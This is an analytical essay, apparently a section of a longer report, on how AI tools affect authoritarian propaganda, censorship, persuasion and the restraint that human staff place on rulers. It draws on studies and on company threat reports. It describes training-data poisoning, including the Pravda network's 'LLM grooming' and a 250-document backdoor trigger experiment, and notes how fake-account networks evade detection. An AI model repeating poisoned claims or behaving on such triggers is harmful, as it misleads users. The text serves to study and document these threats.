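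Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little more than the name of the source. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues dated the switch from some of the model's notes, which the operators had accidentally published. The notes included a statement that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to publish.

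Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the two periods:

| Measure | Before the switch | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles a day, with the busier months before the switch as 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mixture of topics in an average article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

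The last three rows compare June with October, using software that rated how well each description fitted an article. Coverage of guns and crime still rose after an adjustment for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

For the mixture of topics, another program estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. With p as a topic's share, the measure is:

H = −Σ p log p

An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article is divided among more topics. Wack and colleagues conclude from the increase in the average score that the site covered a broader range of topics. But they averaged the scores of individual articles, so the increase shows that individual articles became more mixed. A site that published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero. The site's new sources are better evidence of breadth. The model could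 translate Russian state media and add a cynical slant to mainstream reports that lacked one.

Wack and colleagues tested whether quality suffered by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible with either set.

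GPT-3 did well in this comparison, since experienced writers at other outlets had written the older articles. But it did not replace any writers at DC Weekly, where people had been copying and pasting those articles. The study doesn't show how many people ran the site before or after it began using GPT-3, so it is evidence of expansion but not of a smaller staff. The operators may also have received more money or hired help at the same time, and the study has no similar site without AI for comparison.

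Publishing more articles did not necessarily bring DC Weekly more readers. Its greatest success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress. It was one of just over a dozen invented stories that the operators had carefully prepared. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look real.

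### What the AI companies found

Reports from AI companies cover many more operations, though in less detail. Anthropic and OpenAI both rate the operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads, from 1 to 6. In category 1, the content stayed in one community on one platform. In category 3, it spread through several communities on several platforms, and in category 4 it reached mainstream media. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone believes the content.

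| Operation | Operators | Accounts and output | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Central African Republic | One Russian-speaking coordinator, plus station staff | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
| "No Bell", aimed at sub-Saharan Africa | One ChatGPT user | At least four Facebook pages, plus articles by an invented expert | About 3,000 followers on one page, plus readers of African news sites | Low 4 |
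| "Fish Food", for the Russian network Rybar | Several ChatGPT users | Posts in Russian, English and Spanish | 1.4 million subscribers on the main Telegram channel | High 3 |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Users at three institutions, one with dozens of activists | Campaign plans and posts in six languages | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms | 3 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | Videos on three platforms | 3 |
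| Campaign for the United Arab Emirates | One Claude user | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Several platforms | 3 |
| French advertising agency | One Claude account | About 70 news sites, over 320 X accounts and 8,913 articles | Little engagement | 2 |
| Election platform for Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No sign of spread to real communities | 2 |
| Kenyan politics | One person | Batches of 50 tweets | One platform | 1 |

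The French agency shows how much writing one account can do. Its 8,913 articles appeared in about 20 languages. If a person had needed an hour to rewrite each one:

8,913 hours ÷ 1,800 = about 5 staff-years

Without AI, the agency would have needed a team, because no single employee could have written in all those languages. Anthropic found little sign that real people read the results. By contrast, the Russian coordinator in the Central African Republic reached the public every day through a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded in 2017.

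Anthropic also describes four people who used Claude to write or edit for Russian state media. One, at a state-owned broadcaster, used Claude to prepare screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air. Claude did a sub-editor's work in a newsroom that already had professional editors and an audience. Anthropic says Claude allowed one employee to produce far more than before, but gives no evidence that any of these outlets cut jobs.

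The coordinator at the radio station in the Central African Republic used AI to control the staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a three-strikes dismissal process. The coordinator also had it score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep or fire. This resembles the phone tracking of Chinese grid workers. The station still needed people, but the coordinator could check more closely whether they wrote what he wanted.

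### Why more text does not bring more readers

One batch of tweets from Fish Food comes close to an experiment. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts. One account had more than 600,000 followers, and its tweet got over 150,000 views. The least-viewed tweet got 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. ChatGPT wrote both tweets from the same prompt, so the difference in views probably came mostly from the accounts.

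Suppose that an operation tried to make up for a small audience by posting more:

150,000 ÷ 57 = about 2,600 tweets

Musser's estimates imply that writing the tweets by hand would cost about $1,160 and generating them with AI would cost about $26. But the same few hundred people would see most of the tweets. To reach 150,000 different people, the operation would need thousands of small accounts with separate followers.

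AI can also help fake accounts avoid detection. The platform built for Malaysia made new accounts behave like real ones for a while before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, 2025) draws on interviews in Taiwan and India, which suggested that AI helped people work across languages and formats and avoid human and automated detection. But social media companies also remove accounts, and an account that lasts still has to attract followers.

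Most of the operations in these reports failed to do so. Anthropic says that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. The two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report, one about data centres and electricity prices and the other about American tariffs, never got beyond category 1. Propagandists had this problem before the current models. Doppelganger, a covert Russian operation, imitated Western news sites. CyberScoop reports that Meta called it the most persistent covert Russian operation it had seen since 2017, but saw little sign that real audiences on its platforms spread the fake outlets' articles.

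These failures may make finding an audience look harder than it is. Anthropic stopped several operations before they had time to build one, and the French agency might have done better with another year. Companies also can't count the campaigns they fail to notice, which probably include some of the most skilful. Still, the operations that reached people mostly used an audience somebody else had built, such as a radio station's listeners or Rybar's subscribers.

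Some propagandists try to reach their opponents' audiences. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes Operation Overload, which emails its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate. A newspaper that debunks a fake video also shows it to readers who would not otherwise have seen it.

Making text easier to produce may even increase the amount that nobody wants to read. The officials in Zhanggong sent in their posts to prove they had done their work, and the Malaysian platform let its operators set how many artificial views a politician should receive. A client who pays per post or per view may get many of them without influencing any voters.

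### Hundreds of people who also use AI

The Chinese "cyber special operations" described in OpenAI's February 2026 report are the best example of AI added to a large staff. The user's reports mention 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

Their results abroad were poor. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments:

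150 ÷ 50,000 = 0.3 percent

The user also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

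Writing is only part of what these teams do, which helps to explain why they are still so large. They also file false complaints, look for influencers willing to help, and forge documents. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, and operators posing as American immigration officials warned a dissident that his statements had broken the law. If 300 operators spend a fifth of their time writing, a model that did all the writing would free 60 of them, but the other 240 would still be needed for the remaining work.

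OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure for operations that combine online manipulation with offline coercion. This is convincing for harassment, because a fake obituary of a dissident can work even if only the dissident reads it, and the user claimed that some targets had posted less or given up entirely. It is less convincing for the campaign against Takaichi, because that campaign aimed to turn the Japanese public against her.

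The figures also exclude most of the posts. The user described tens of thousands of posts on foreign platforms and millions on Chinese ones, but gave no audience figures for the Chinese platforms. In China the government can remove competing posts and doesn't have to worry that a platform will delete its accounts, so low engagement on X is weak evidence of what the same teams achieve on Weibo.

Chinese agencies also buy propaganda from private companies. OpenAI thinks the people behind the data-centre campaign worked on the social media team of a technology company with provincial government clients. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) covers documents from another Chinese company, GoLaxy, that researchers at Vanderbilt University examined. The documents describe a system that uses AI to study people's social media profiles and produce propaganda tailored to them.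 Such documents are good evidence of what a company offers but poor evidence of how many people its accounts reach.

An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI has made it cheap enough for many more firms to sell disinformation services. Total employment in propaganda could therefore rise even if each firm needs fewer writers. A small firm can now invent an event and the news coverage of it. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes Chinese operatives who had ChatGPT write hostile comments about a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Communist Party. They then used it to write an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

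### Propaganda that people read through a chatbot

The Decoder reports that most pages in the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites, get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month and that the content is meant for AI systems. A chatbot that searches the web may find a Pravda article and repeat its claims to someone who has never heard of the site. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls this "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

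NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33 percent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). Lawfare gives a similar figure, 31.75 percent, from a July 2024 audit of stories linked to another Russian operation, Storm-1516. Newer chatbots may perform differently.

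These rates apply only to questions about stories that NewsGuard had picked because they were false. How many people a chatbot misleads also depends on how many ask about such stories. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot in a month, and one in 10,000 asks about one of them:

100 million ÷ 10,000 × 33% = 3,300 people

That would be more than three times the monthly readership of a typical Pravda page, but still a small audience for a national propaganda campaign.

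A chatbot's operator can block a website from its search results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that removing propaganda from a model's training is much harder, and presents early evidence that such material has entered training data. It cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. It is probably harder to make a model give a false account of a war that thousands of other documents describe correctly.

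The volume of text may matter more when propaganda is aimed at software that collects web pages rather than at people. A thousand near-identical articles would annoy a human reader, but they might make a false claim more likely to appear in search results or training data.

### Finding and removing posts

A censorship system with a language model can work in four steps:

1. A simple program blocks posts that contain banned words, links or images.
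2. The language model reads the remaining posts and scores them for political sensitivity.
3. The system deletes posts with high scores, publishes those with low scores and sends the doubtful ones to a human censor.
4. The platform uses the censor's decisions as examples to improve the model.

King and colleagues found that Chinese censors leave up much criticism of officials but remove discussion that could lead to collective action. A list of banned words can't reliably separate the two. "The mayor is a thief" may stay up, while "let's all take a walk past the town hall on Saturday" may be a call to protest. Censors can use a language model to judge from the rest of the conversation whether such a message is a call to protest, though this will sometimes lead to the deletion of ordinary invitations.

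Suppose that people publish 100 million posts a day on a platform, and a censor needs ten seconds for each:

100 million × 10 seconds = about 278,000 hours, or 34,700 censors on eight-hour shifts

If the model handles 99 percent of the posts by itself, about 350 censors can check the rest, compared with the 34,700 needed to read every post. Without the model, the platform would hardly have employed that many people. It would have relied on banned words and user complaints, so much of the gain would come from reviewing more posts.

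Censorship is easier to automate completely than most other parts of state control because wrongly deleting a post does the government almost no harm, and the post's author may never learn why it disappeared. A wrongful arrest, by contrast, takes up officers' time and creates a grievance. The platform has slightly more to lose from wrongful deletions, since too many drive users away. But failing to delete a call to protest could harm it much more, so it has reason to set the model strictly and to keep some human censors for difficult cases.

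There seems to be no reliable count of China's human censors before and after language models. Much of the work takes place inside private companies, so government payrolls wouldn't show a decline. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, the user listed censoring unfavourable comments among the tasks of the special operations, which still employed hundreds of people.

These teams can't delete posts on foreign platforms, so they try to get the platforms to do it. The user described a campaign against Hui Bo, a government critic on X. Operators posted abusive replies to his tweets and provoked him into arguing back. They then filed thousands of complaints about his answers, hoping to trigger X's automated enforcement. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the copies. Some complaints against other targets included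 AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

The operators needed many people or accounts to file the complaints, but the platform's own software could do the censoring. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the operators had filed the complaints. At the end of November 2025, X was restricting Hui's account and his imitators appeared in its search results, but he was still active there.

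## Whether AI persuasion changes minds at scale

Researchers measure persuasion as a change in what people believe or do, compared with similar people whom nobody tried to influence. They usually ask participants how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, and ask again. If the group that had the persuasive conversation ends up 10 points higher on average than the other, the effect is 10 percentage points. That could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50.

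Propaganda can also work without persuading anyone. A citizen who finds the evening news absurd may still conclude that a government able to keep it on the air is too strong to challenge, and so stay away from protests. Researchers who surveyed her opinions would wrongly count the broadcast as a failure.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The most demanding test of AI persuasion comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited through the survey site Prolific. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

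| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about a point, which may have been chance.

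The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It produced an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But people easily give away a pound they have just received, and the result doesn't show that an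 AI could get them to join a party or inform on a neighbour.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments answered. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

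### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested which features of an AI system matter most for persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues.

| Change to the system | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
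| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, added to open-weight models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is evidence against the idea that AI propaganda works mainly by exploiting each person's weaknesses. It doesn't rule out what Amodei fears, propaganda tailored to one person over years, because participants had only short conversations and the models knew little about them.

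Choosing among replies made small models much more persuasive. The researchers trained a second program on past conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the program picked the one it predicted would have the largest effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propaganda ministry could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without asking an American company for access.

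More persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that a system with the most persuasive combination of features would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

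False claims didn't seem to persuade people better than true ones. Models told to make up information made slightly more false claims but were no more persuasive. It's more likely that models make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce many.

The 2026 experiments suggest that listeners won't correct a persuader's false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. A fundraiser may care about accuracy to protect its reputation, but a propagandist using a false name has little reason to.

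### From one conversation to a whole population

The effect on a population depends on three quantities:

average shift = effect per conversation × share of people who have one × share of the effect that lasts

The two sets of persuasion experiments supply the first and third. The best figure for the second comes from a small trial by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They bought advertisements from Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, or 0.9 percent. With the 2026 figures for the size and survival of the effect:

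12.9 points × 0.9% × 15% = about 0.017 points

Average opinion among everyone who saw the advertisement would move by less than a fiftieth of a point on a 100-point scale. But each number could be different:

| Quantity | Low value | High value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per conversation | 8.3 points, with a simple instruction to persuade | 15.9 points, with the most persuasive system | 1.9 |
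| Share that lasts | 15 percent, after 5 to 10 months | 40 percent, after one month | 2.7 |
| Share of people who have the conversation | 0.9 percent, with an advertisement and $1 | 50 percent, if a service that half of adults use starts it (assumed) | 56 |

Average opinion moves by about 0.01 points if all three values are low and by about 3 if all are high. Nearly all of that range comes from how many people have the conversation, the least known of the three. Even 0.9 percent may be too high, because writing two messages is not the same as talking for 14 minutes. Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises research for focusing on how persuasive a message is and neglecting how many people encounter it.

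The calculation also assumes one conversation per person. No experiment has settled whether the effects would add up if someone talked to the same chatbot every week, or whether that person would stop listening.

Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation for the United States, using the 5-point rise in policy support that remained five weeks after a conversation. If 130 million adults saw the paid advertisement, about 1.1 million would write two messages and some 57,000 would change their position. The researchers estimated the cost at $48 to $74 per person persuaded, depending on the recruitment method, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements.

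That comparison favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey survives in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. The median expert said 14 percent, and showing the advertisement once costs 5 cents:

5 points × 14% = 0.7 points, or 0.7 people persuaded per 100 viewers

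$0.05 ÷ 0.7% = about $7 per person persuaded

On that assumption, ordinary advertising is several times cheaper than the chatbot. The study's chatbots were older models and persuaded people about as well as the videos did. A newer model might be more persuasive, but people would still have to be willing to start a conversation with it.

The same problem limits how much a government gains by replacing human persuaders. Suppose that it wanted a 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million adults:

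50 million × 14 minutes = 11.7 million hours, or about 6,500 staff-years

Holding 50 million of these conversations would take a human staff about 7 percent the size of the Stasi's full-time staff, so a determined government could have paid for it long ago. A language model would hold them for far less, $2.5 million at Chen and colleagues' estimate of 5 cents per conversation, but the government would still need to get 50 million people to take part.

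### Paid participants, rival persuaders and elections

The researchers paid participants for their attention, which is an obvious objection to the findings. But in the 2025 experiments, people could collect their fee after two exchanges, and they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the effect would hardly have lasted for months if people had only said what the researchers wanted to hear. These are good reasons to believe the conversations changed minds, but they don't show that many people would start one without payment. The researchers acknowledge that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

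Opponents can also use persuasive AI. In a free election, the effects of two parties' equally good chatbots might cancel out, but neither set of experiments tested opposing chatbots on the same person. In a dictatorship, access to the audience matters more than access to the model. An opposition group could run an open-weight model nearly as persuasive as the government's, but the government could block the group's website and delete its accounts.

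Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for. A government that controls those companies could also make that decision.

Many past campaigns changed few votes. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will continue to read little political news and that durably changing public opinion on a large scale will remain difficult. They expect larger effects from AI that makes monitoring and production cheaper for groups with few resources, and from state control over how companies develop AI. The experiments with debaters don't contradict their doubts about persuasion, because an AI that beats a world champion in a chat still reaches only the people who open the chat. A few thousand votes can decide a close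 election, but 57,000 people are 0.04 percent of 130 million.

The experiments took place in Britain and the United States, where participants could disagree without danger. People in a dictatorship might distrust a chatbot they associate with the state. They might also tell a researcher that it had convinced them when it hadn't.

### Propaganda as a show of strength

A dictatorship may not need to convince people if it can discourage them from acting against it. Huang (2015), a political scientist, argues that much Chinese propaganda does this. His example is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the main evening news programme on state television. Viewers ridicule its stiff style, and many have called for reform, but the programme hasn't changed. Huang thinks the government shows its strength by broadcasting it anyway, which would explain why it keeps a programme that doesn't win people over.

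He tested the idea on Chinese university students, who have to take courses in political education. Students with more exposure to this propaganda were no more satisfied with the political system. But they were more likely to believe that the government was strong enough to keep control, and less willing to take part in dissent. The evidence is a correlation, and students who attend every compulsory class may already be more cautious.

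Propaganda can signal strength only if a weak government would find it too expensive to imitate:

cost to a strong government < benefit < cost to a weak government

Suppose the benefit of propaganda is worth 10, and producing it costs a strong government 4 and a weak one 15. Only the strong government will produce it, so citizens can infer strength from seeing it. If AI cuts both costs by 90 percent, to 0.4 and 1.5, a weak government will produce it too, and citizens can no longer infer strength from a flood of official articles.

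AI only makes propaganda easier to write, though. In a later article, Huang (2018) describes the deterrent as the government's capacity to impose unpersuasive messages on society. Keeping a dull programme on national television for decades or making millions of students sit through a course takes power, and a government still needs that power when a language model writes the lecture. For propaganda of this kind, AI-generated text should weaken the signal of power very little.

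Posts that Chinese officials write while posing as ordinary citizens are different, because readers who think citizens wrote them can't see them as a show of the government's strength. AI makes such posts cheaper to produce but no more intimidating. If readers come to suspect that software wrote most of the praise they see, that praise may also do less to make the government look popular.

### How a state can shape a chatbot's answers

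People already use chatbots for other reasons, so a state that influences the answers doesn't have to recruit an audience. It can influence them directly by regulating the company that runs the chatbot. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, news reports pointed out that the model's answers closely matched the Chinese government's political preferences.

A state can also influence the models of companies outside its control, because those models learn from text on the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for training, for articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with such articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese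 Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded all official websites would still train its model on many copies of the same passages.

The researchers gave the open-weight model Llama 2 extra training on government-scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 articles called China a democratic country. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

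Commercial models show the pattern this experiment would predict. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and English, then translated the answers into one language. Human judges who didn't know the original language of each answer found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time.

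The researchers then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more GPT-3.5 favoured its government when answering in its language. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the much newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and Chinese writers may describe China more kindly than English ones do even without government pressure. The experiment with Llama partly addresses this, since scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how much state media a commercial model was trained on.

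State media can also reach users through a chatbot's web searches, as the Pravda network's articles do. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when users asked in their own country's language, 16.7 percent of AI systems' citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6 percent when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial ones with the same share of web traffic.

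Speakers of small languages may be the most exposed, because less independent text exists in those languages to balance what the state publishes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. The Chinese authorities could therefore affect what foreign chatbots tell Uyghurs abroad, even though commercial models still handle the language too poorly for surveillance.

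None of this yet shows that readers change their minds. Waight and colleagues measured the answers and did not measure the opinions of people who read them. A slightly favourable answer probably has much less effect than a chatbot that argues for 14 minutes, but far more people might see it. Suppose that it moves a reader by 1 point, that 30 percent of adults read such answers, and that the effect fades as quickly as in the 2026 experiments:

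1 point × 30% × 15% = 0.045 points

This is still tiny, but it is more than twice the result for the advertised chatbot, even though that chatbot's effect per conversation was 13 times as large. People who use a chatbot every day would also receive such answers repeatedly, and would have less reason to be suspicious than if a campaign had approached them.

Developers can remove some of this material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that Russian state propaganda was filtered out of the training data for TildeOpen, a language model for European languages. The filtering went beyond official websites because Russian law punishes people for contradicting the state on subjects such as gay rights, so even private Russian pages on those subjects tend to repeat the state's view. Filtering out propaganda is much easier than replacing the independent articles that Russians were too afraid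 to publish.

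## Whether human staff restrain rulers, and whether machines end that restraint

An official who dislikes an order can refuse it openly or shirk, by doing the job slowly, badly or only on paper. She can also leak the order to outsiders or defect to the other side. If AI takes over her job, the ruler no longer has to worry that she will do any of these things. How much he gains depends on how often staff have stopped rulers, and on whether the AI or the company that built it might refuse instead.

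| Form | Who has to do it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Enough people to leave the order undone | Quick replacements |
| Shirking | Many people, each a little | Close supervision |
| Leaking | One person with access | A public that can't act on the news |
| Defection | Usually an armed unit or a senior official | A ruler who still looks likely to win |

### Leipzig, Beijing, Moscow and the NSA

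On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched round the centre of Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had brought in some 8,000 police officers, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many residents feared a massacre. Some militiamen refused to take part. Local Party leaders telephoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and held their forces back.

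Conscience explains only part of the commanders' restraint. The marchers outnumbered the men in uniform by almost nine to one, so the commanders may have held back because they expected to lose control. The Stasi's surveillance officers had not refused any orders, and the leadership knew the march was coming, but it lacked people willing to stop it.

Four months earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian openly refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The authorities replaced him and later imprisoned him, and the army attacked the protesters anyway.

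In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent troops into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, was resisting them from the parliament building. Some tank crews joined Yeltsin, and officers of the KGB's special unit Alpha refused to storm the building. The coup collapsed on its third day. Unlike the Chinese leaders, the plotters had no time to find replacements, and every unit that changed sides made them look more likely to lose.

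One person can expose a secret programme even when many others who know about it keep quiet, as happened at the NSA. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working there as a system administrator, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress ended that programme two years later. Soon after the leak, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced that he would cut about 90 percent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work. He wanted to do this partly because staff might leak secrets, and he proposed it long before language models could do an analyst's job.

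### How often people refuse

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. He varied the situation:

| Situation | Share who went on to the strongest shock |
|---|---|
| The experimenter gives orders in the room | 65 percent |
| The experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 20 percent |
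| Two colleagues, both actors, refuse first | 10 percent |
| Somebody else gives the shocks and the volunteer helps | Over 90 percent |

When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, some volunteers shirked by giving weaker shocks than he had ordered without telling him. The last row is the most relevant to surveillance, because a clerk who indexes letters only helps somebody else do the harm. If Milgram's results carry over, the staff AI can replace most easily are also the least likely to refuse.

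Some volunteers may have guessed that the shocks were fake. The historian Christopher Browning studied real killings in *Ordinary Men*. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland let his men opt out of shooting about 1,500 Jews, and only about a dozen of some 500 did so at once. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it, while the rest finished the massacre.

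Refusal at that rate does little when one person can take over another's work. It matters more when a case has to pass through several hands. Suppose that five officials handle each case in turn, and each has a 10 percent chance of quietly blocking it:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59% of cases get through

If software takes over four of the five jobs, 90 percent of cases get through. The calculation assumes that the officials decide independently and that nobody notices the missing cases.

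### Two states that watch equally well

Imagine two states that examine the same share of their people's messages, movements and payments. One does this with 90,000 security officers, about as many as the Stasi had, and the other with 900 officers and a language model. Their ordinary police forces and armies are identical.

| Order | 90,000 officers | 900 officers and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch everyone who signed a petition | Some officers leave out friends and relatives | A few engineers change the instructions for the whole country |
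| Keep the list secret | Thousands of people could leak it | A few hundred could |
| Keep watching during a walkout by 90 officers | Hardly anything changes | Watching may stop if the 90 include the engineers |
| Arrest 500 organisers tonight | Fails if the police refuse | Fails if the police refuse |
| Shoot at a crowd | Fails if the soldiers refuse | Fails if the soldiers refuse |

The difference is largest for leaks. If each officer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

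90,000 officers: 1 − 0.99999^90,000 = about 59%

900 officers: 1 − 0.99999^900 = about 0.9%

The larger state can expect a leak in most years, and the smaller one about once a century. But each of the smaller state's 900 staff probably has access to far more than an ordinary officer in the larger state, so one leak there could expose the whole system.

The smaller state can also afford to buy loyalty. If an officer costs $20,000 a year, it saves:

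89,100 × $20,000 = about $1.8 billion a year

With a tenth of the savings, it could raise each remaining officer's pay by $198,000. The model would use up some of the savings, but 900 people are also much easier to vet and watch than 90,000. This ruler is safer in ordinary times but more exposed in a crisis to a few engineers acting together.

Surveillance can't take the place of an army, whether people or AI systems carry it out. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that the Securitate, the secret police of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers but still couldn't keep track of everyone all the time. He fears that a future dictator could do so with AI. But Ceauşescu fell in December 1989, when the army changed sides, and monitoring every Romanian would not have given him other troops to replace it.

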